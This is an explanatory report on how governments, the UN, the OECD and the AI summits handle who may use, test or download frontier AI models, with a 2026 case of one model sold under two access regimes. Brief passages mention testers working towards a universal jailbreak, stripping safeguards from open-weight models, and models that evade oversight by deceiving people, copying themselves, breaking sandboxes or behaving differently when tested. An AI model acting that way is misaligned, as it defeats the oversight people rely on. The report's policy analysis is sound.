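# International agreement on who may use advanced AI models, and on what terms: the UN, the OECD and the AI summits

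## What governing access to an AI model means

Access governance means deciding who may use an AI model, who may test or alter it, and who may download a copy. An AI model, the trained core of an AI system, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. People in almost every country use these models or are affected by them, but there is no common international rule on who should decide which people and countries may use, test or download them.

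Companies have mostly decided for themselves who may use their AI models. *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer et al., 2024), a paper by 18 experts whom the Carnegie Endowment brought together from AI companies, universities and civil society, observed that a few for-profit companies had made most release decisions for highly capable models, weighing commercial incentives and emerging norms largely in private. By 2026 governments had begun to step in. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described governments that wanted a say in when developers release frontier systems and who may use them. In the same month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from the US developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

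### The three components of access

*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, December 2024) defines model access as the ways people, organisations and systems can interact with or inspect different parts of a model, and divides it into three components.

A *model aspect* is a part of the model, or a piece of information about it, that the developer can share. Weights, code, training data and outputs are all model aspects.

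An *access style* is what the developer permits someone to do with an aspect of a model. The main styles come from the taxonomy in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023). They include sampling (sending the model an input and reading its output), inspecting its internals, fine-tuning it (training it further on chosen data) and modifying it directly.

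An *access group* is a set of users to whom the developer gives the same access. Examples are the developer's staff, government testers, outside auditors, academic researchers and the general public.

Governing access means deciding which groups should have which styles of access to which aspects of a model, and under what circumstances. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, call the set of permissions for one model its access regime. In their example, a company gives the model's weights to an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Trusted researchers can fine-tune the model through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. The public gets a chat window.

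Not every aspect supports every style, and new kinds of model may bring new styles, so Kembery and colleagues treat the existing lists as provisional.

### One model, four kinds of access

*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products that Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, both built on the same model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security teams and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Government testers had worked on the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic did not offer the weights for download, so the last row of the table below is hypothetical.

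| Access group | Model aspect | Access style |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Outputs, with all safeguards on | Sampling, by chat or API |
| Vetted security teams | Outputs, with cyber safeguards lifted | Sampling |
| Government testers, before release | Outputs, and the behaviour of the safeguards | Sampling, including deliberate attempts to break the safeguards |
| Anyone, if Anthropic published the weights | Weights | Sampling, inspecting, fine-tuning and modifying, on the user's own hardware |

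The public can use Fable 5 only through servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers screen the requests. At launch they looked for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using one model's outputs to train another). When they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. Anthropic said this affected under 5% of sessions on average. The company also keeps all traffic for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests, though it may not recognise every misuse in that record.

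This kind of access can also end immediately for all users. Three days after the launch, a US government order barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched the models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the shutdown lasted 18 days because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. A shutdown does not affect answers that users have already saved, or models already trained on those answers.

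Vetted security teams face fewer automatic blocks when they use a model, so more depends on knowing who they are. Anthropic at first chose its partners itself, in consultation with the US government. By 9 November 2026, the date of *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, organisations could apply through two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. Anthropic requires data retention for those in the cybersecurity programme so that it can monitor for misuse, with some exemptions. OpenAI similarly reserves unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models for vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners, according to Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Either company can revoke one organisation's access without affecting the others. The weakness, as Biometric Update points out, is that each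 company sets its own criteria for whom to trust and when to suspend them.

Providers can narrow access by limiting the tasks a model is used for, as well as by vetting customers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an example, a code-scanning product through which enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme.

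Government testers need access before anyone else has it. Before the launch of Fable 5, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. In a short initial window, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. If the developer hosts the model during such tests, it can log the testers' queries and close their accounts afterwards. It cannot take back what they have learned, but those findings are the purpose of the tests. If the institute instead receives a copy of the weights, as in Kembery and Reed's example, the developer cannot see how they are used and has to rely on the institute's security and its promise to delete the copy.

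When a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without sending requests to the developer. The developer then has no traffic to screen and no account to close. It can take down its own download page, but existing copies continue to work. Bateman and colleagues broadly favour open release, but accept that its harmful effects can be irrevocable, and extremely difficult or impossible to monitor or restrict with current technology. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) goes further and would allow full frontier capability only through recorded, accountable access.

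### Why "open versus closed" is too crude

Public debate usually reduces access to a choice between open and closed models. Kembery and colleagues object first to the term "open-source", because people have used it for many different access regimes and it suggests a comparison with software that may not fit. Open-source software comes with code that a programmer can read and analyse in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that most downloadable AI models are better described as open-weight, because their developers publish the weights but not the training code or the data. Even with the weights, nobody can yet analyse a model as fully as ordinary code.

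Other researchers had already tried to replace the two camps with a spectrum. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists levels of access that run from models outsiders cannot use at all, through API access, API fine-tuning and downloadable weights, to models whose weights, data and code are all free of restrictions. Kembery and colleagues find such schemes helpful but still misleading, because they suggest that usefulness and risk rise steadily with each step, and in the same way in every field. Fine-tuning, for example, may matter a great deal to people who want a model to work well in a language with little training data, but add almost nothing for a firm that summarises contracts.

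A scale of openness also doesn't show which groups have access to a model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would rank the same, since users reach both through Anthropic's servers, yet one passes requests for help with hacking to a weaker model and the other answers them, because the two serve different access groups. Kembery and colleagues make the related complaint that research at the time dealt mostly with public access and weights, and paid little attention to access for company staff, auditors, safety institutes and governments.

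Users may also be able to work out information about one component of a model from their access to another. Researchers have recovered parts of a commercial model just by querying it, so a company that shares only outputs may be sharing more than it intends.

The paper criticises Bateman and colleagues, among others, for describing openness as a spectrum, which is a little unfair. They do call it a "multifaceted spectrum", but they also say that releasing weights is not always necessary or sufficient to gain the benefits of openness. For example, they say a closed model from a transparent non-profit that supports users in poor countries free of charge could serve some of the aims of openness better than an open-weight model with poor documentation and little ability in languages other than English.

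### Two ways to get access wrong

Access can be too loose or too tight, and Kembery and colleagues give three ways in which each error does harm.

When access is too loose:

- Attackers may find it easier to get past a model's safeguards or to extend its abilities. More information about the model, such as the reasoning it writes out before an answer, could help them. Older models without safeguards might help them break into newer ones.
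- Unsafe models can spread worldwide with no means of retrieving them. One mistaken release creates a risk in every country, and for an indefinite time.
- Governments and developers lose sight of who is using a model and for what, which leaves them less prepared for misuse and accidents. Openness about the model can in this way reduce what anyone knows about its use.

When access is too tight:

- People lose valuable uses of the model, in some cases with little reduction in risk.
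- Power over advanced AI, and the benefits from it, gather in fewer hands. Speakers of less common languages suffer if they may not adapt a model to their needs, and those who control access may abuse that control.
- Safety research slows down, because researchers need substantial access to do it well. Bucknall and Trager, who reviewed earlier studies and interviewed AI researchers, found that lack of access frequently limited research, and that the access required varied greatly from one research area to another.

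Both errors can occur in a single product. Fable 5's safeguards sent most questions on biology and chemistry to the older model, including legitimate questions from scientists, and Anthropic acknowledged at launch that the safeguards were stricter than ideal. Five months later, the company recorded about 55% fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic could loosen the restrictions gradually because it still ran the model.

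A developer that has published weights has no such option. This is a good reason to be more cautious about releasing weights than about offering a chat service, but restriction also has drawbacks. If today's models carry little risk and later ones carry more, now is the best time for safety research, and releasing models later cannot make up for the lost years. When the paper appeared, nobody knew how large the two kinds of error were in practice. In an appendix, Kembery and colleagues describe both the risks and the benefits of giving different access styles to different groups as "highly unclear".

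### Why the question is international

The case for international agreement rests on the second harm on the first list, because weights that a developer publishes lawfully in one country are available in every other, whatever the law there. A state can forbid its own companies to publish weights and still face the same risk. Kembery and colleagues add that governments without a shared approach are likely to adopt different ones and so undermine each other's rules. Few such rules existed at the end of 2024. Their survey found no major legislation that explicitly distinguished between access styles.

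This argument is strongest for model weights. With a hosted model, the developer can, at least in principle, apply different terms in different countries, so one country's lax rules matter less to its neighbours. But restrictions also cross borders. In June 2026, customers outside the United States lost access to Fable 5 because of a decision their governments had no part in. A common rule would have to deal with both problems, and states worried mainly about dangerous models spreading may want a different rule from states worried about being cut off.

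Kembery and colleagues look to three forums for such a rule: the UN, the OECD and the AI summits.

The United Nations has 193 member states, each with one vote in the General Assembly, which adopts resolutions by consensus or by majority. Its resolutions on subjects such as AI do not bind members, while a treaty binds the states that ratify it.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has about forty members, which normally act by consensus. Most are high-income democracies, and they include the United States but not China. The OECD's formal Decisions bind its members, but its AI principles are a Recommendation, which is not binding.

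The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The host government of each summit invites other states, companies and researchers. Governments negotiate a closing declaration that each may sign or refuse, and the declarations create no legal duties.

Senior officials can put pressure on these forums but cannot decide for the members. On 23 November 2026, at the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The summit's closing text was a political appeal, not an agreement, as the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung noted in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

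Kembery and colleagues propose three stages for international bodies. They give the intervals in months, and the dates below are counted from the paper's publication in December 2024.

| Interval | Date | What international bodies should do |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | December 2025 | Host discussions that aim to build consensus among member states around access governance based on evidence |
| 24 months | December 2026 | Host discussions that encourage member states to require companies in their jurisdiction to follow best practice on access, and that identify disagreements of fact and of value |
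| 36 months or more | From December 2027 | Host discussions that support commitments on responsible access governance |

The paper suggests the AI summits as a venue for the first stage, along with the international scientific report on AI safety. The third-stage discussions "may cover" how states could share the work of evaluating new models, or how to implement verifiable agreements that many nations could adopt in future.

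Under the timetable, international bodies only have to hold discussions at each stage. The second-stage talks should encourage states to impose requirements on companies, but the paper sets no date by which those requirements must be in force. Verifiable agreements are a possible subject for the third stage, but none has to be reached by December 2027. International bodies could therefore keep to the whole timetable without producing a binding rule, which makes it a lenient standard. As of early December 2026, the first date passed a year ago and the second has arrived.

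## What the AI summits have agreed since 2023

Four AI summits have taken place: at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Each ended with a declaration that all attending states could sign. At Bletchley and Seoul, smaller groups of governments and companies also agreed separate texts, which contain most of what the summits have produced on testing models before release.

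### How a summit reaches agreement

Each summit's host chooses the theme and drafts the declaration. The think tank CSIS observed in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that Britain had considerable freedom to build an agenda around its own AI goals, and that South Korea and France would soon have the same freedom.

Diplomats usually finish a summit's text before the leaders arrive. On 2 December 2024, EU governments authorised the European Commission to negotiate the statement for the Paris summit. Their delegations discussed drafts at three meetings in January, and the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, as the Council of the European Union recorded in *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). By the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened, all delegations had voted in favour, according to the Council's *End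 of Written Procedure* (2025).

The New Delhi text was ready even earlier. *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that the Council's staff sent to EU delegations on 10 February 2026, is almost word for word the declaration that governments endorsed at the end of the summit. The draft leaves the number of countries blank and has the letters A, B and C where their names would go.

This procedure is quick. The EU approved the text of the Paris summit less than twelve weeks after the Commission's first note on it. Summits also let companies sign commitments alongside governments, and give hosts an occasion to announce new bodies. Britain and the United States launched AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, counts the network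 of such institutes among the summits' most tangible results.

Nobody is responsible for following up on what the summits agree. None of the four declarations provides for a secretariat, reports by the signatories or a review of earlier promises. Each new host starts with its own draft and can leave out whatever the last summit did not finish.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The European Union and 28 states, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, agreed the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). New Zealand joined a year later. The governments accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They said developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing, and supported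 helping developing countries build their own AI capacity. The declaration does not ask developers to let outsiders test a model before release, and it does not address whether a developer may publish a model's weights.

The main agreement on access came on the second day, from a smaller group of ten states (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States), the EU, and leading AI companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. China did not take part. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), these governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outside evaluators test frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after release. They planned to share the results, where safe and appropriate, with other countries where the developer would offer the model.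 The UK government presented this as a move away from leaving judgements about safety to the companies alone.

The group's statement did not specify what access evaluators would get to a model. An evaluator who can only send a model questions learns much less than one who can fine-tune it or inspect its weights, and the statement would allow either. It also put the developer's home government in charge of arranging the tests. A country without a frontier developer would therefore depend on another government choosing to share the results, although the statement left that country free to protect its own citizens.

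*AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the UK government's summaries of the round-table discussions, some of which covered open models. One group acknowledged that open models help transparency and research, but noted that nobody can withdraw a dangerous one after release. It called for an open discussion of how to balance the benefits and risks. A group on the role of scientists wanted to discuss open and closed release "but not too heatedly". These summaries are the chair's record, and no government signed them.

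Four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to testing before release. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had yet to give the UK institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The practice has since become at least partly established, as the institute's work on Fable 5 before its launch in June 2026 shows, but it still depends on the developer's consent.

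### Seoul, May 2024

The same ten states and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul and a statement of intent to work together on safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts. China is not listed in any of them, and neither is Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley. Mexico and New Zealand are listed for the first time.

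The summit's goals now included innovation and inclusivity as well as safety, but the ministers' statement is still the most detailed text on dangerous models that a broad group of states has accepted at any of the summits. The ministers gave two examples of abilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might be able to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

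The ministers recognised their increasing role in "promoting credible external evaluations" of models that could pose severe risks. This was weaker than the language of the smaller group at Bletchley, which had spoken of making sure that evaluations took place, both before and after release. But the ministers' statement included countries outside that group, such as India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda.

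The ministers also planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society on thresholds, the levels at which a model's risks would become severe without safeguards. They wanted proposals ready for consideration before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* called this a first step towards global standards.

### What companies promised in Seoul

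Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the start of the Seoul summit. They included most of the large American developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The Chinese company Zhipu.ai also signed, although China's government signed none of the Seoul texts. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

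The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. The companies undertook to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of results from independent evaluators and home governments "as appropriate"
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, explain how it chose those thresholds, and give specific examples
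- decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and continue developing or deploying it only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below that level
- not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its risks below the thresholds
- publish a safety framework covering these points before the Paris summit, and report publicly on how they carry it out.

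The promise not to deploy is the closest the summits have come to a rule on access. If a company keeps a dangerous model off the market, nobody outside the company can use it, in any country. However, the company also sets the threshold, tests the model and judges whether its safeguards are good enough, so it could keep the promise by setting the threshold high. Governments may give "input" on the thresholds. The thresholds should also fit any relevant international agreements that the company's home government has joined, but no such agreement contained thresholds. Companies can also change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

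The commitments contain no separate test for publishing weights. Companies promised to protect unreleased weights, and they may consider how a model will be deployed when they set thresholds. A cautious company could therefore demand much stronger evidence of safety before offering a model for download than before opening a chat service, but a company that applied one threshold to both would also comply.

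Most of the detailed information goes to the government of the country where a company has its headquarters. Companies may withhold material from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share it with "trusted actors", and the text names these home governments. The governments of other countries where people use the model have no claim to it.

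Some of these promises are easy to check, while others are very hard. Anyone can see whether a company published a safety framework by February 2025. An outsider would need the company's test results and some way to judge its safeguards to find out whether it deployed a model above its own threshold. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but they didn't name anyone to do it or give any outsider a right to the evidence.

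*New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the commitments but complained that people paid almost no attention to what companies' existing safety plans said or whether the companies followed them. The post described the situation at the time of signing, so it isn't evidence of how the companies behaved afterwards. The delay after Bletchley in giving a government institute pre-release access is firmer evidence that voluntary promises can fall behind schedule, since such access is fairly simple to verify. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough and when it would push for mandatory ones, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

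### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a broader scope than the previous two. The programme covered AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Fifty-eight states, including China and India, signed the closing statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission, according to the copy on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) has a longer list, which includes the UN, the OECD and non-state bodies such as Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

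The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the international AI declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the British government agreed with much of it but thought it lacked enough "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint exactly what the government disagreed with.

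The US government did not give its reasons for not signing, the Law Gazette noted. In his speech to the summit, Vice President JD Vance warned against overly precautionary regulation and said he had not come to talk about AI safety. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* says Washington reportedly objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity. The UK, by contrast, wanted more on security, while the US apparently disliked much of what the statement already contained. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which had all signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the list of signatories, though their absence alone does not show that they refused.

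The signatories treated access mainly as a matter of availability. They wanted to make AI accessible to narrow digital divides, and to avoid a market dominated by a few firms. Theirs was also the first summit declaration to favour open models, "in compliance with countries frameworks". This suited the host, since CSIS had already described open-source AI as a core element of French strategy. The statement does not address the warning at Bletchley that nobody can recall an open model. Nine countries, including France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power, auditing and help with building models.

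The statement includes a short paragraph on trust and safety, which commends the first two summits and notes the voluntary commitments companies made there. The statement does not mention external evaluations or the proposals on thresholds that ministers in Seoul had hoped to have ready by then.

### New Delhi, February 2026, and the next summit

The New Delhi Declaration, from India's AI Impact Summit, has the most signatories of any of the summit declarations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations had backed it when it was released. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 90 states,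 the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The states include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Of the 28 states that signed at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are not on the list.

The endorsing governments recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries can develop and use AI. They took note of a voluntary charter for the "democratic diffusion" of AI and of several other voluntary platforms and guidelines. They saw a role for open-source applications "where appropriate". The declaration's passage on security refers to "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not use the words "frontier" or "safety", and it does not name the three earlier summits.

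Britain's signature is hard to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris, because the New Delhi text contains even less on global governance and no discussion of national security. The American change of position is easier to understand, since the text repeatedly stresses voluntary action and respect for national sovereignty. But the US gave no formal explanation for its refusal in Paris, so nobody outside its government can be sure how much the wording mattered.

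The US government endorsed wider access to AI resources in the New Delhi declaration in February, but in June it barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This tested what the declaration was worth to countries without frontier developers. The order broke none of the declaration's undertakings, because "access" in the text means help with obtaining AI in general. The text does not assure users of a particular model that they can keep it, or give them a right to be consulted before they lose it. Fortune noted that many had hoped the summit would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some of them left with mixed feelings.

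Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027. Nicolas Miailhe, whose organisation AI Safety Connect holds a meeting at each summit, mentioned the location at a New Delhi session recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). As host, Switzerland could put thresholds and external testing back on the agenda, but the New Delhi declaration gives it no work on either to continue.

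### Did the wider agenda weaken the work on safety?

The change in the summits' names, from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in New Delhi, reflects a change in the texts. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, says that people working on AI safety had expected the process begun at Bletchley to survive a shift in priorities, and were left wondering where to go next. The handling of the thresholds supports their complaint, since governments had set a deadline for that work and the declaration from the summit where it was due does not mention it.

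*Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by Tasioulas, Cofone and Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, criticised the outcome in Paris but approved of the move away from the earlier focus on safety. The number of African states signing rose from three at Bletchley to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi, which is another reason to see some merit in the move. For many of these countries, the cost of AI and the power of a few foreign companies are more immediate problems than the testing of unreleased models. The ten states behind the Bletchley testing plan are all wealthy, and several have leading developers of their own.

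This is a good argument for adding subjects to the agenda, but it does not show that governments had to drop testing and thresholds to make room. In Seoul, ministers covered safety, innovation and inclusivity in one statement, which Indonesia, Kenya and Rwanda signed. The later hosts' priorities and the new US administration's hostility to regulation seem more likely causes of the change than the arrival of poorer states.

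The loss was also greater in the declarations than in the practical work. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* found that political momentum had faded at the main summit in Paris, but that events around it showed progress in research on managing AI risks. Such events could even satisfy the first stage of the timetable that Kembery and colleagues proposed, which called only for discussions. But the second stage is meant to encourage requirements on companies, whereas the New Delhi declaration favours voluntary measures led by industry.

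### What the texts contain on access

No summit text settles who may use a frontier model, when a developer may publish its weights, or on what grounds a government may cut off users in other countries. The table lists what each text contains.

| Text | Agreed by | Testing and evaluators | Open models | Wider availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the US and China | Developers responsible for safety testing | Nothing | Help for developing countries to build capacity |
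| Bletchley testing statement, 2023 | 10 states, the EU and leading companies, without China | External evaluation before and after release | Nothing | Test results for other countries, where safe and appropriate |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | 27 states and the EU, without China | Governments to promote external evaluation where risks could be severe | Nothing | Easier access to AI resources for small firms, universities and individuals |
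| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first | Outside evaluation "as appropriate"; no deployment if risks cannot be kept below the company's own thresholds | Protection of unreleased weights only | No specific promise |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and UK | Nothing | Favoured, within national frameworks | A priority, with a new platform for public-interest AI |
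| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 90 states, the EU and one UN agency, including the US and China | Nothing on testing before release; shared tools and benchmarks | Open-source applications "where appropriate" | Voluntary charter on access to AI resources |

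## The case for a shared scientific assessment first

The summits produced little agreement on access to frontier models. One explanation is that governments were negotiating rules before they had agreed on the facts. People who hold this view want states to first assess the risks and benefits of different kinds of access together, and then discuss who should have which kind.

The argument for a shared scientific assessment starts from the claim that states with different values can still accept the same evidence. Suppose one government wants to stop a developer publishing the weights of a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, while another wants the weights published so that its companies can adapt the model to local languages. The two may never agree on how to weigh safety against independence. But part of their dispute is the factual question of how much the model would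 help an attacker who already has older models, textbooks and the internet. If it would help very little, the first government loses its main reason to object, and if it would help a great deal, the second government knows what risk its neighbours would also face if the weights were published.

Another argument for a shared assessment is that it would help an agreement last. A government that accepts a rule but not the facts behind it can easily abandon the rule when it becomes burdensome, by claiming that the danger was never real. That claim is harder to make if the government's own experts helped review the findings.

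Kembery and colleagues hold a version of this view. Their timetable begins with a year of evidence-based discussion and introduces requirements on companies only in the second stage. Many of the scientists who write the international assessments also see shared evidence as the foundation for policy, as does António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General. He told the New Delhi summit that the world needed "less fear" and "more facts and evidence", according to an AFP report published by SpaceDaily. But he does not want governments to wait for complete knowledge. When the UN's scientific panel published its first report, he urged leaders to use the shared evidence to act together and "without delay", according to a United Nations announcement.

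### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park had already asked for such an assessment. An interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, appeared in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The first full edition, renamed the *International AI Safety Report*, followed in January 2025, and the team published two shorter updates later that year. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. This work continued even as each summit's host dropped parts of the previous agenda.

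The 2026 edition focuses on "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable general-purpose models. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and leads a writing team of more than 30 people, mostly from universities, research institutes and non-profits. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to three sets of reviewers:

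- an Expert Advisory Panel, to which 29 states, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a representative
- a group of senior researchers
- representatives of companies and civil society.

The government nominees give only technical feedback. The writers consider all the comments and adopt those they find appropriate, and Bengio is ultimately responsible for the result. No government or company can veto a finding.

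Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the report before publication, which gave several of the firms whose models it assesses some opportunity to influence it. They could also correct mistakes that outsiders would miss. No major Chinese developer was among the company reviewers. Chinese contributions came from the government's nominee and from individual researchers, including two senior advisers at Tsinghua University.

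The 29 states include China, India, the United Kingdom, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. The United States, which had nominated an adviser for the first edition, is not among them. Even the listed states have not endorsed the findings, since the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it.

The forewords to the 2026 edition, by British and Indian ministers, give some support to the idea that governments can share evidence even when their priorities differ. Both ministers recommended the report to policymakers. The British minister wrote mainly about trust, security and growth, while the Indian minister tied safety to inclusion and called for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data.

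The writers generally avoid policy recommendations. To recommend a rule on open weights, they would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and they note that the answer may vary by region. But their chapter on open-weight models does include a recommendation that few people would object to, which is that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks" if the world is to avoid catastrophic harm.

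### What the 2026 edition found on access

The writers accept the main factual claims of both camps on open-weight models. People with few resources can study and adapt these models, and run them without sending sensitive data to another company. Without them, communities in poorer regions could miss out on many of AI's benefits. But malicious users can remove an open model's safeguards, or study it for weaknesses that similar closed models share. Removing a model from a hosting site deters casual misusers, but determined ones can still find copies.

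Developers can make some open models safer by filtering dangerous material out of the training data. There is evidence that this can resist malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training, although it may also remove useful abilities.

They estimated that the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists, restricting a closed model only delays wide access to similar abilities by months. Restriction may still be worthwhile, because defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses.

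The paper discusses marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible, as one way to decide whether to publish a model's weights. It also warns that small increases in risk from many releases can add up to a large total. A developer that compares its model only with the one published last month will almost always find the difference acceptable.

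Developers can also choose options between full secrecy and publication, such as staged release, in which they offer a model to progressively larger groups, and the vetting of individual users. The safety frameworks that companies promised in Seoul treat these options differently. In the versions reviewed, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level. Naver would open a system with identified risks only to authorised users or withhold it, depending on its use. G42 mentioned open-source release only for its lowest risk level. There was no established way to check a company's own judgement that a risk was acceptable before it released the model.

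Independent evaluators with limited access or resources may miss serious faults, so finding no faults does not show that a model is safe. Some models can now detect when they are being tested and may behave differently. Companies also have internal systems that are more capable than the ones they offer to the public, and most outside researchers cannot study them.

Governments could use these findings to narrow their disagreement on access. A government that favours open weights could no longer argue that developers can withdraw a dangerous model later, and one that favours restriction would have to admit that much of the burden falls on poorer users and independent researchers. Governments would still have to decide which consideration should prevail.

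### The UN's scientific panel

UN member states decided in September 2024 to create a scientific body of their own. The commitment was part of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, according to the United Nations page on the new body. Negotiations on its terms began in January 2025, and delegations had reached a fifth reading of the draft by mid-May, according to the calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*. On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, establishing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

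The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets these rules:

- The Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years.
- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends a list of members, whom the General Assembly appoints.
- No more than two members may have the same nationality or affiliation, and UN employees may not serve.
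- Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep these disclosures up to date.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing country.
- The Panel produces one report a year, which should be relevant to policy but not prescriptive, and thematic briefs when it considers them necessary.
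- Its work covers only the non-military domain.

The last rule limits what the Panel can contribute on access, because governments may restrict a model for its military value and the Panel cannot examine that reason.

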